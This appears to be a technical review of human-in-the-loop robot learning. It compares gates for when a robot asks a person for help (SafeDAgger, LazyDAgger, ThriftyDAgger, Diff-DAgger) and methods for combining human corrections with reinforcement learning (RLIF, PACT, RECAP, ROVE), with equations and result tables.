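On a simulated highway, a car going 60 miles per hour had to pass slower traffic by staying in its lane or moving left or right. The teacher supplied single actions instead of whole demonstrations, and all five versions started from the same 300 actions.

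| How the training states were chosen | Labelled actions | Time in contact with another car |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose, with no signal from the robot | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot asked, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Robot asked, separate thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Robot asked and teacher corrected | 703 | 0% |

The robot chose more useful states than the teacher did when the teacher had to guess what it needed. But a robot that asks for help only when its confidence is low won't ask about mistakes it makes confidently. Most of the remaining collisions came from changing lanes slightly too close to another car. The robot had stopped asking for help by then, and only the teacher's corrections eliminated the collisions.

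When either the robot or the teacher could start a handover of control, the robot's requests supplied 83% of all labels, but the teacher's corrections supplied 73% of the last 100. Training with both also had fewer collisions than training with corrections alone, 188 against 278. This suggests that the teacher should still be able to intervene late in training, when the robot rarely asks for help. The study used only one teacher, who was also one of the researchers, and a simulator that paused for every request.

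A robot that asks for help when its confidence is low can also ask too often. If the teacher sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the classifier's confidence stays low there however many examples the teacher gives, and the robot keeps asking which way to go even though either side would work.

### Asking when the robot expects to disagree with the person

SafeDAgger, from Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, adds a second network that predicts whether the policy's action would differ from the expert's. A state counts as unsafe if

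$$\lVert \pi(s) - \pi^*(s) \rVert^2 > \tau .$$

The second network learns this from states where the expert's action was recorded. During an attempt, it predicts without the expert's input, and the expert takes control when the prediction is "unsafe".

Zhang and Cho chose $\tau$ so that roughly a fifth of the first training examples counted as unsafe. In a racing simulator, a cloned policy with this gate drove every test lap without leaving the track. The expert was in control 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic, and both shares fell as training continued.

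The expert in these tests was a program, which can take over instantly and for a single step, but a person needs warning. Zhang and Cho also trained the second network to predict disagreement one second ahead and saw a similar trend, although a second may still be too short for someone who isn't already watching.

A bigger weakness is that the size of a disagreement is a poor guide to its importance. A difference of a few millimetres between how the robot and the person would move the memory module hardly matters in open space, but at the mouth of the slot it determines whether the module goes in. Because the same threshold $\tau$ applies in both places, the robot asks for help too often in open space or too rarely at the slot.

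### Asking when several policies disagree

In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) replaced the single policy with several networks trained on the same data. The networks tend to agree near the training examples and to diverge elsewhere, so the variance of their actions, $\sigma^2(s)$, measures how unfamiliar a state is. The robot may act only if

$$\sigma^2(s) \le \chi \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \bar a(s) - \pi^*(s)\rVert^2 \le \tau ,$$

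where $\bar a(s)$ is the networks' average action. The first condition is the doubt rule and the second is the discrepancy rule.

Menda and colleagues compared the two rules on a simulated pendulum, setting the thresholds so that each rule let the policy act in the same number of states. The doubt rule let the policy act in states close to the training data. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered states where it matched the expert by chance, and these were often dangerous. On a simulated running figure, the doubt rule produced a better policy for the same loss of performance during training. Using both rules together made training safer still.

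However, the discrepancy rule needs the expert's actual action whenever the doubt rule would let the robot act. A program can supply it easily, but for people this brings back the labelling work that makes DAgger tiresome. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, points out that this work has a benefit, because an expert who already supplies an action at every step can take over without first having to decide to. *DropoutDAgger* (2017), by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, measures doubt with less computation by running one network repeatedly with different units switched off at random and measuring the spread of the results.

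Either way, the robot learns only whether a state is familiar. Menda and colleagues assume that unfamiliar states are risky because experts avoid danger, but they acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where every successful attempt must pass close to failure. The memory-module slot is one such bottleneck. Every demonstration used to train the networks includes the approach to the slot, so their predicted actions may differ little there, even though this is where attempts usually fail.

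### Why giving control back needs its own threshold

SafeDAgger uses the same test to decide when the person takes control and when the robot gets it back. If the threshold is 1.0 and the predicted disagreement goes 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1, the person gets control at the second step, loses it at the third and gets it back at the fourth, without having time to move the robot out of trouble.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) made two changes to prevent this. First, the threshold for returning control, $\beta_R$, is lower than the threshold for taking it, $\beta_H$. A heating thermostat similarly switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't keep switching back and forth. With $\beta_R$ at 0.25 in the example above, the person would keep control until the disagreement fell below 0.25, well under the level that started the intervention.

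Second, the robot stops relying on a prediction once the person is in control. It compares the person's actions with what its own policy would have done, and takes back control when the actual difference is below $\beta_R$. LazyDAgger also adds small random disturbances to the person's actions so that the training data cover more of the surrounding states.

In simulations of three walking and running figures, with a trained network as the supervisor, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer context switches than SafeDAgger and learned policies that were as good or better. Hoque and colleagues then tested the switching rules with a human supervisor and a real two-armed robot that had to smooth, align and fold fabric. The policy was no longer learning, so these trials measured success with human intervention allowed.

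| Ten fabric trials with each gate | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 2 | 8 |
| Context switches, both directions | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | 34 | 43 |

Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures came from running out of the 15 actions allowed, because control returned to the robot before the person had finished helping. LazyDAgger had no failures of this kind. In SafeDAgger's other three failures and both of LazyDAgger's, the robot needed help but no request for help was triggered. A better rule for returning control can't prevent these failures, because the same predictor triggers requests in both methods.

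### Combining novelty with the chance of failure

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addressed the bottleneck problem by having the robot also estimate whether it will succeed. The method uses two measures.

Novelty is the disagreement among five policies, each trained on a different random sample of the human data. For an action with $d$ components,

$$\mathrm{Novelty}(s) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\pi_k(s)_j\big],$$

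where $k$ runs over the five policies.

Risk comes from a critic that estimates the chance of reaching the goal if the robot takes action $a$ and then carries on alone:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q_G(s,a).$$

The critic's training target is 1 when the task is complete and otherwise $\gamma\,Q_G(s',\pi(s'))$, the discounted estimate for the next state. With $\gamma = 0.9999$ and at most 175 steps, discounting lowers the estimate by less than 2%, so $Q_G$ is close to a probability of success. The critic learns from both human and robot actions, including occasional extra attempts that the robot makes alone. A rough estimate is enough because the critic only has to identify risky states, not choose movements.

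While the robot has control, it asks for help if

$$\mathrm{Novelty}(s) > \delta_h \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{Risk}(s,\pi(s)) > \beta_h .$$

The person keeps control until both

$$\lVert \pi(s) - \pi_H(s)\rVert^2 < \delta_r \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Risk}(s,\pi(s)) < \beta_r .$$

The risk test relies on a critic, whose estimates are unreliable in states unlike any in its training data. The novelty test compensates for this by making the robot ask for help in those states, whatever the critic estimates. During an intervention, the comparison with the person's actions guards against the same unreliable estimates.

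The user does not set the four thresholds directly. They choose a budget $\alpha_h$, the share of time steps at which the robot should ask for help, and the system derives the thresholds from data:

- $\beta_h$ and $\delta_h$ are the $(1-\alpha_h)$ quantiles of risk and novelty over the states that the robot has visited. With $\alpha_h = 0.01$, the robot asks when a state would rank among the riskiest 1% or the most novel 1%.
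- $\beta_r$ is the median risk over the same states.
- $\delta_r$ is the average difference between the robot's and the person's actions in the states the person visited, measured after the policy has trained.

Suppose $\beta_h$ is 0.7 and $\beta_r$ is 0.3. A robot wedges a ring against the side of a peg, and the risk rises to 0.8, so the robot asks for help. The person pulls the ring free, which lowers the risk to 0.5, but keeps control until the ring is where the robot succeeds more than 70% of the time and would do roughly what the person is doing.

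Setting the thresholds this way removes a lot of tuning, but it controls how often the robot asks for help, not how much risk it accepts. If a poor policy has an estimated risk of 0.9 in half the states it visits, the 1% threshold is at least 0.9, and the robot will continue through most states where it is likely to fail. The budget also doesn't limit how long an intervention lasts.

### Peg insertion and cable routing

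Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated arm that picks up a ring and threads it over a fixed peg. Both grasping the ring and placing it are bottlenecks. Each interactive method started with 30 demonstrations, followed by 10,000 time steps of shared control in which a person intervened through a keyboard. Plain cloning used 45 demonstrations instead. The budget $\alpha_h$ was 0.01.

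| Method | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Autonomous successes | Successes with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24/100 | – |

The intervention and action counts cover successful training episodes only. Hoque and colleagues left out failures because these run to the time limit and would make poor policies look busier. An appendix gives totals for all episodes, and subtracting the 2,687 actions in the initial demonstrations shows what happened during the 10,000 shared steps:

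| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Intervention rate | Successful training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 42% | 76 of 86 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 17% | 83 of 83 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 10% | 37 of 67 |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 15% | 48 of 73 |

With a budget of 1%, the person still drove the robot 42% of the time. The budget roughly controlled the requests, which novelty triggered at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%. But each intervention lasted about 49 steps, compared with 14 under HG-DAgger and 5 under SafeDAgger.

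ThriftyDAgger's policy therefore learned from more than twice as many corrective actions as HG-DAgger's, which probably explains part, but not all, of its 16-point lead. Without the novelty measure, ThriftyDAgger still collected 2,555 corrective actions, 50% more than HG-DAgger, but succeeded in only 49 of 100 trials. Without the risk measure, it also succeeded in 49, but it collected only 936 corrective actions, so the drop from the full method could be due to a worse gate, less data or both.

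ThriftyDAgger also did not outperform the human-gated HG-DAgger on a harder simulated task, stacking one block on another. It succeeded 52 times in 100 and HG-DAgger 56, although ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions during training (4,196 against 2,858). LazyDAgger succeeded 40 times and SafeDAgger 3.

In the physical test, a da Vinci surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 steps of shared control, ThriftyDAgger succeeded on its own in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10 of 15. A policy cloned from the initial demonstrations never succeeded. With human help available, both interactive methods completed all 15 attempts. They used much closer amounts of human control this time, with 347 actions for ThriftyDAgger and 301 for HG-DAgger. A difference of two successes in 15 could easily be chance,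 so the result mainly shows that the robot's requests for help were about as useful as the person's own choices of when to intervene.

### What an intervention costs the person

Counting human actions leaves out the effort of stopping other work, finding out what the robot is doing and getting hold of the controls. ThriftyDAgger's burden formula includes it:

$$B = C\,(L + I).$$

$C$ is the expected number of interventions in an episode, $I$ is the average number of human actions in each, and $L$ is the number of time steps lost in switching to the person and back. Ten interventions of two actions each take $10L + 20$ time steps, while two interventions of ten actions each take $2L + 20$. If $L$ is 15, the totals are 170 and 50 time steps, although the person performs 20 actions in both cases.

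Human actions per episode in the peg-insertion results already equal $C \times I$, so the burden per successful episode is $0.88L + 43.6$ for ThriftyDAgger, $3.89L + 19.8$ for SafeDAgger and $1.46L + 13.2$ for LazyDAgger.

| Steps lost per intervention, $L$ | ThriftyDAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.6 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 52.4 | 58.7 | 27.8 |
| 60 | 96.4 | 253.2 | 100.8 |

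ThriftyDAgger costs the person less than SafeDAgger when

$$L > \frac{43.6 - 19.8}{3.89 - 0.88} \approx 8 ,$$

and less than LazyDAgger only when

$$L > \frac{43.6 - 13.2}{1.46 - 0.88} \approx 52 .$$

If each step takes a second, these break-even points are 8 seconds and nearly a minute. Walking across a workshop to the robot might take a minute, but switching windows on a computer would not.

ThriftyDAgger looks worse when the failed episodes are included. Its break-even point against SafeDAgger rises to about 10 steps, and it has none against LazyDAgger, because over the whole of training it needed slightly more interventions (84 against 82) and four times as many human actions. But its robot succeeded far more often, both during and after training. ThriftyDAgger therefore uses more human time to get a better policy, which makes its name somewhat misleading.

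The LazyDAgger paper uses a slightly different formula, $B = LC + D$, in which $L$ is the latency of a switch, $C$ counts switches in both directions and $D$ is the total number of human actions. In the fabric trials, LazyDAgger used 9 more human actions than SafeDAgger and 32 fewer switches, so its $B$ was lower whenever one switch took longer than 0.28 of an action ($9/32$). Folding fabric involves a few slow, deliberate movements, and almost any switch takes longer than 0.28 of one. On the three simulated figures, the break-even latencies were 0, 4.3 and 7.6 steps.

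Neither formula counts the time a person spends watching the robot. For HG-DAgger, $C(L+I)$ counts only the 1,705 steps when the person was driving, although they had to pay attention for all 10,000. With a robot gate, they could have spent the rest of the time on other work. This advantage grows when one person looks after several robots, as in ThriftyDAgger's user study.

A person who isn't watching takes longer to respond, so the robot has to be able to wait. The LazyDAgger paper assumes that the task can pause during a transfer, and the peg-insertion simulator paused until the person pressed a key. Waiting is easy for an arm holding a memory module but not for a moving car or a drone.

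### Gates for diffusion policies

Disagreement between policies is harder to interpret when a policy can represent several ways of doing the same thing. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in several passes to produce an action. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, it can learn both routes, and repeated samples will then differ widely even though the training data covers the situation well. Menda and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming the expert mostly acts in one way.

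*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) uses the policy's own training error instead. During training, the system adds known noise to a recorded human action, and the network learns to predict the noise. Its prediction error is the denoising loss. During an attempt, the robot can calculate the same loss for the action it is about to take. The loss should be low for either route around the obstacle and high in a situation the policy has not learned. This requires only one policy and no separate predictor of disagreement.

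The robot asks for help when this loss stays above a threshold for several steps in a row. Khanal and colleagues use the same rule in DISEIL to mark where failures begin. The threshold is a quantile of the losses on the training data, and the system recalculates it after each retraining. Waiting for several high values prevents a single spike from triggering a request, but it delays the request. If the rule requires five high values and the robot takes ten actions a second, it asks 0.4 seconds after the first high value.

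Khanal and colleagues also compared the gates directly, using the same diffusion policy, starting data and expert for every gate within each setting. These are the success rates after 20 new demonstrations:

| Task and observations | SafeDAgger | DropoutDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, exact positions | 82.0% | 84.8% | 85.9% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
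| Pushing a block, images | 78.1% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| Wiping, exact positions | 88.0% | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| Wiping, images | 69.6% | 83.2% | 84.4% | 69.2% | 88.6% |
| Opening a door, exact positions | 91.8% | 92.5% | 88.8% | 89.6% | 93.2% |
| Opening a door, images | 82.4% | 81.8% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% |

Diff-DAgger did best in all six settings. Its lead is clear for pushing the block, but smaller than the standard error in both door settings and in wiping with exact positions. Two further settings, lifting an object with each kind of observation, show little about which gate is better because every gate reached at least 97%.

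SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger did badly on the image-based wiping task. SafeDAgger depends on an extra network that predicts disagreement, and ThriftyDAgger depends on an extra critic network. These networks may not have had enough data to learn from images. The other three gates take their signal from the policy itself.

The comparison doesn't show which gate is least demanding for a person, because software acted as the expert in these tasks and the budget didn't count context switches or time spent driving. Like the other measures of familiarity, denoising loss doesn't estimate whether the attempt will succeed. A policy that has learned to press down on a slightly tilted memory module could have a low loss even though pressing down is the wrong action.

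Vision-language-action models that generate actions by denoising could in principle use the same gate, but setting the threshold would be harder. Khanal and colleagues retrained each policy from scratch after every demonstration, so its training losses all came from the task at hand. A large pretrained model has also learned from many other tasks and robots, and a quantile of its losses over all that data might be far too high or too low for fitting a memory module.

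## Carrying human data from one stage into the next

A policy that only imitates people is unlikely to become much faster or more reliable than they are. To improve further, the robot has to practise with reinforcement learning, but switching to it can destroy much of what the robot learned from the demonstrations.

### Why the policy can get worse

Cloning trains the policy network to match the person's actions, and reinforcement learning then trains the same network to maximise the critic's estimate, $Q(s,\pi(s))$. The weights that are best for the first goal are generally not the best for the second, so the policy starts to change as soon as reinforcement learning begins.

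The critic determines the direction in which the policy changes, and after ordinary cloning the critic's weights are still random. If they assign a high value to pressing harder on a tilted memory module, the policy learns to press harder. Training corrects this estimate only after the robot has pressed harder and failed, and by then the policy may no longer align the module properly.

Pretraining the critic on the demonstrations solves only part of the problem. Successful demonstrations contain few bad actions, so the critic's values for most bad actions are guesses. The policy is then trained to choose the action with the highest value, which tends to be one the critic overestimates.

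### One loss for both phases

Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, kept the imitation goal in place throughout reinforcement learning. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, their loss is

$$L = \lambda_{BC}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(s^E)-a^E\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda_A\,Q(s,\pi(s)) \;+\; \lambda_Q\,L_Q .$$

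The first term pulls the policy towards the person's action $a^E$ in each demonstrated state $s^E$. The second pulls it towards actions with a high estimated value. $L_Q$ trains the critic by temporal-difference error. The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term.

A case with a single direction of movement shows how the first term limits the damage from a bad critic. Say the critic wrongly values movements further to the right, with a constant slope $g$. The two pulls on the policy balance at

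$$a = a^E + \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_{BC}}\,g ,$$

so the error shifts the action by a fixed distance, and doubling $\lambda_{BC}$ halves that distance. Without the imitation term, the policy would keep moving right until it reached the robot's limit. The same term also holds the policy back when the critic is right and the person's action was poor. It acts directly only in the demonstrated states, and its effect elsewhere depends on how the network generalises.

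Training has two phases. First, the actor and the critic both train on the demonstrations with the full loss, which is possible because the recordings include rewards. The 2018 Cycle-of-Learning proposal did not have rewards at this stage. Then the robot practises, and every training batch takes 25% of its data from people and 75% from the robot's own attempts. Without a fixed share, the human data would gradually lose influence, because 20,000 human steps among a million robot steps would make up only 2% of a random batch. Many later systems use equal shares of human and robot data, including HIL-SERL, the method behind the memory-module results of Luo, Xu and colleagues.

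Goecks and colleagues tested each component on a simulated lunar lander, a craft that has to come to rest on a pad using a main engine and side thrusters. It received a reward at every step. These are averages over the whole of training, from three random seeds:

| Method | Average reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 261.8 | 22.5 |
| No pretraining | 253.2 | 46.5 |
| Batches chosen by size of critic error, no fixed human share | 245.2 | 37.7 |
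| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 153.0 | 69.5 |
| Cloning alone (100 test attempts) | −48.8 | 27.7 |
| Cloning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | −57.4 | 50.1 |
| Full method without the imitation loss | −105.7 | 196.9 |

Cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning did no better than cloning alone and much worse than learning from scratch. This version lacked all three of the imitation loss, the critic's pretraining and the fixed share of human data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most.

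The version without the imitation loss is more informative. It had the same pretraining phase and batches as the full method and kept up with it for the first few hundred thousand steps, then declined, with several sudden collapses. An untrained critic can't explain a failure that late. Errors in the critic probably accumulated without an imitation loss to keep the policy near actions that worked. The standard error of this version's average, −105.7, is too large to show that it was worse than the one above it. The reinforcement learning algorithm was itself unstable, since it also lost much of its progress after about four million steps when learning from scratch.

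Pretraining had little effect on average performance but a large effect on early performance. Without it, the policy began well below the clone and took several hundred thousand steps to catch up. This delay hardly matters in a simulator, but a physical robot taking ten actions a second would need more than eight hours for 300,000 steps. The fixed share of human data made no clear difference here either, but when the reward came only at the end of the attempt, training without that share broke down after about 1.3 million steps.

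The same problem appears on physical robots. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, freeze a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations and train a second network to adjust its actions:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{res}} .$$

The adjustment $a_{\text{res}}$ starts at zero, so the robot initially performs as well as the clone. An imitation loss then pulls the adjustment towards $a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{base}}$ wherever a person has demonstrated or corrected, and the reward includes a small penalty based on the timing of interventions.

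A simpler version, with interventions but without these three features, did worse than the frozen policy on all five tasks. On routing a cable with three cameras, its success rate fell from 70% to 0%, while the full method reached 100%. With only the imitation loss removed, the method succeeded 20% of the time on the easier of two peg-insertion tasks, compared with 36% for the frozen policy alone and 100% for the full method. Iavorskaia and colleagues ran this last test on only one task, but the result agrees with the lunar lander result.

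### What an intervention shows besides the right action

The timing of a person's takeover is also informative, because the robot's last few actions before it were probably bad and the actions that nobody interrupted may have been acceptable.

Sirius, the system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) present in *Robot Learning on the Job*, uses both inferences. It sorts the data into demonstrations, interventions, ordinary robot actions and robot actions just before an intervention. The policy then trains by weighted cloning,

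$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

with a high weight $w$ for interventions and a low one for the actions that preceded them. According to Iavorskaia and colleagues, that low weight is zero. The robot's other actions stay in the training data, on the assumption that it usually behaves reasonably when left alone. Sirius raised success by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware over earlier methods, but these figures cover the whole system and can't separate the two inferences.

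Other methods turn the takeover into a penalty. HIRL, the 2017 scheme by Saunders and co-workers, was an early example. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, went further and dropped the task reward altogether:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over at the next step,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The critic therefore estimates the negative of the discounted number of future takeovers, and the policy learns to avoid them. The person's corrections need not be good examples to imitate. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, penalizing the takeover teaches the policy to stay out of that situation, whereas imitating the driver would teach it to brake hard.

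In simulated benchmarks, RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger, and its lead was larger when the expert was worse. In one of the main set-ups, when a reference critic rated the robot's action sufficiently below the expert's, a simulated expert took over with a set probability, such as 95%. Because these takeovers were informatively timed by design, the results show what RLIF can do with well-timed interventions but do not measure how well real people time theirs.

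RLIF also depends heavily on what it means when the person does not intervene. Zero is the highest possible reward, so a robot that hovers safely above the slot gets a perfect score unless the person interrupts it for doing nothing.

### Are the actions before a takeover really bad?

People take time to react, so the mistake may come several steps before the takeover. Iavorskaia and colleagues therefore spread the penalty over the robot's last three actions before a takeover, using values of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. The robot takes seven actions a second, so this covers about 0.4 seconds. The penalties are tiny compared with the reward of 10 for a success, but training without them reached only 92% on the easier peg task and still needed frequent interventions after 30 minutes. The full method reached 100% in 8 minutes. Using the timing of takeovers evidently helped on this task, but if people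 reacted more slowly, the penalty would fall on the wrong actions.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a method that tries to locate the robot's mistake before a human takes over. PACT trains a model on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far the task has progressed. It flags a stretch before the takeover in which estimated progress falls, and ends the stretch once progress has started to rise steadily. In the flagged stretches, the robot's direction of movement differed from the nearest demonstration by 64 to 83 degrees, depending on the task, compared with 39 to 55 degrees elsewhere. This supports treating the flagged actions as mistakes, but not everything the robot did before a takeover.

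Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward these mistakes. If a person frees a jammed module and the attempt then succeeds, the critic spreads the value of that success back to the movement that jammed it. PACT checks the critic at the moment of takeover. If the critic values the robot's proposed action more highly than the person's, the method calculates the excess,

$$A_{\text{cf}} = \max\big(Q(s,a_{\text{robot}})-Q(s,a_{\text{human}}),\,0\big),$$

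and subtracts it from the critic's training targets in the flagged stretch. It subtracts the full amount at the end of the stretch and about 5% at the beginning, where the link to the takeover is less certain.

PACT averaged 82.5% success over five real tasks, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. On an insertion task, removing PACT's critic correction lowered success after 30 minutes from 90% to 60%. PACT also trains the policy directly to prefer the person's action, and removing this training lowered success to 80%.

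Compared with the reward that followed in the recorded attempts, HIL-SERL's critic overvalued the flagged actions on all five tasks. PACT's critic undervalued them on all five, and its error was larger on four. However, the recorded reward includes attempts that succeeded after a person intervened, so it overstates what the robot would have achieved alone. PACT's lower values may therefore be more accurate than this comparison suggests.

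A lack of intervention is harder to interpret than a takeover. The person may have approved of what the robot was doing, noticed a problem too late, or seen a flaw too small to justify interrupting. People stop a robot that is about to crush a module, but they rarely take over just because it is slow.

### RECAP: a label for every action

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence use a learned value function to judge each robot action, rather than assuming an action was good because no human intervened. Their method, RECAP, trains a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The training data include demonstrations, corrections and the robot's unaided attempts.

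A person marks each attempt as a success or failure. The reward is −1 for every step except the last, where it is 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. The value function $V(o)$ learns to predict the total reward that followed each camera observation, so it estimates the negative of the number of steps left before success.

The advantage compares the value now with the value $N$ steps later:

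$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

When RECAP trains on a particular task, $N$ is 50, or one second of movement. If the robot seems to be 1,000 steps from success and a second later seems to be 900 steps away, the advantage is $-50 - 900 + 1000 = +50$, because it has gained two seconds' worth of progress in one. If it makes no progress, the advantage is −50. (The actual system scales these values to between −1 and 0.)

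Each action is then labeled "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" if not. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's new attempts count as positive. The policy receives the label as text before it produces an action, and it learns to reproduce both positive and negative actions through ordinary supervised training. At test time, the system always supplies the positive label.

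Bayes' rule explains why this improves the policy:

$$\pi(a\mid o,\text{positive}) = \pi(a\mid o)\,\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid o,a)}{P(\text{positive}\mid o)} .$$

Suppose the memory module is tilted in its slot, and the robot presses harder 75% of the time and backs off 25%. Pressing earns a positive label in 10% of cases and backing off in 80%. Positive labels then make up $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 27.5\%$ of the data, and backing off accounts for $0.2/0.275$, or 73%, of them. Asking for an action with a positive label therefore raises the chance of backing off from 25% to 73%.

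RECAP also reduces the handover problem because it trains the policy by supervised learning throughout. The value function affects the policy only through the labels on actions that a person or robot has actually taken, so training never searches for actions that the value function overrates. This limits exploration, since the robot finds new solutions only through random variation in its policy or through a person's corrections.

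The full sequence is:

1. Pretrain the value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task, all with the positive label.
3. Collect new attempts, some without help and some with an expert ready to correct mistakes.
4. Retrain the value function on all the data for the task, relabel the actions and retrain the policy. Repeat from step 3 if necessary.

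Both networks restart from their pretrained versions in each round, because continuing from the latest version can let them drift.

RECAP keeps failed attempts, although some secondary accounts say it discards them. The large penalty at the end of a failed attempt trains the value function to predict failure. The policy also trains on the actions in these attempts. Each action is labeled separately, so a good grasp early in a failed attempt can still be labeled positive.

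As an exception to its labelling rule, RECAP marks every human correction as positive, whatever its estimated advantage. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts are inconsistent. RECAP labels the robot's own actions in a corrected attempt in the usual way, so it does not automatically mark those just before the takeover as negative.

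### What RECAP improved

Amin and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot. They measured both the success rate and throughput, the number of successes per hour. The final policy beat the policies from all the earlier training stages on both measures. The changes below are mainly relative to the policy after step 2:

| Task | New attempts | Throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 without help in each of two rounds | Rose by 50% | Near the maximum from the start |
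| Folding varied laundry | 450 without help, 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved, success still below 90% |
| Making a double espresso | 414 without help, 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without help and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level | About 90% for folding and for labelling the box |

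For varied laundry, the researchers tested only button-up shirts, one of the hardest of the 11 clothing types used in training. They also ran the espresso policy for 13 hours straight.

The T-shirt result is good evidence against treating a lack of intervention as approval. The first policy already succeeded most of the time, so an observer would have had little reason to intervene, yet its throughput could still rise by half. For this task, Amin and colleagues set a stricter threshold that marked only about 10% of the data as positive. They collected no corrections because the robot had become nearly as fast as the expert, who therefore found it hard to correct.

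The clearest test of learning without corrections was an experiment in which the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, and success reached 97%. According to the main text, this policy learned without any interventions, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes. The espresso and box tasks have no comparison without corrections, so how much corrections contributed there is unknown.

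Amin and colleagues also compared ways of using the same T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression, which gives less weight to low-advantage actions instead of labelling them, reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also had far lower throughput than RECAP. RECAP may benefit from keeping the poor actions as examples of the "negative" label, although this comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

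### When the corrections are flawed

RECAP labels every correction as positive, which is risky when the robot is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026) studies a humanoid robot from XPENG Robotics with dexterous hands and a 50-dimensional action space. An operator in a motion-capture suit sees through a headset and tries to match the robot's posture before taking over. Even skilled operators often hesitate at first or pull the hand back while they get used to the robot's position.

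The researchers call this period the adaptation stage and separate it from the recovery that follows. A failed attempt ends with a penalty of 500, and an attempt with a takeover receives the same penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. Hesitant movements during adaptation therefore receive a low value because they lead to the penalty, while the recovery comes after the penalty and keeps its high value. If the penalty came at the takeover itself, the hesitant movements would share the recovery's high value.

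ROVE also changes how the value function handles recoveries of mixed quality. Ordinary training estimates the average result. ROVE instead minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\hat V < V\}\big|\,(\hat V - V)^2\Big],$$

where $V$ is the current estimate, $\hat V$ is the training target, and $\tau$ above 0.5 gives more weight to results better than the estimate. If half the recoveries from a certain state take 20 steps and half take 100, the average value is −60. With $\tau = 0.9$ it is −28, so the slow recoveries now look much worse than expected and are more likely to earn a negative label. Videos of people doing the task by hand also help to train the value function, which only needs to see states and not robot actions.

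The policy trains on positive and negative labels, as in RECAP, but human actions are not automatically labeled positive. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which imitated every human action in the same kind of data, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone, and it often reproduced the operators' hesitation.

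The evidence for exactly where to place the penalty is weaker. Moving it to the start of the takeover lowered success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, but with 20 trials per version that is only three successes. Both versions also used a longer lookahead than the default system, which reached 80%. The evidence against imitating every correction is stronger because HG-DAgger fell short on both tasks.

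### Trusting corrections in some directions more than others

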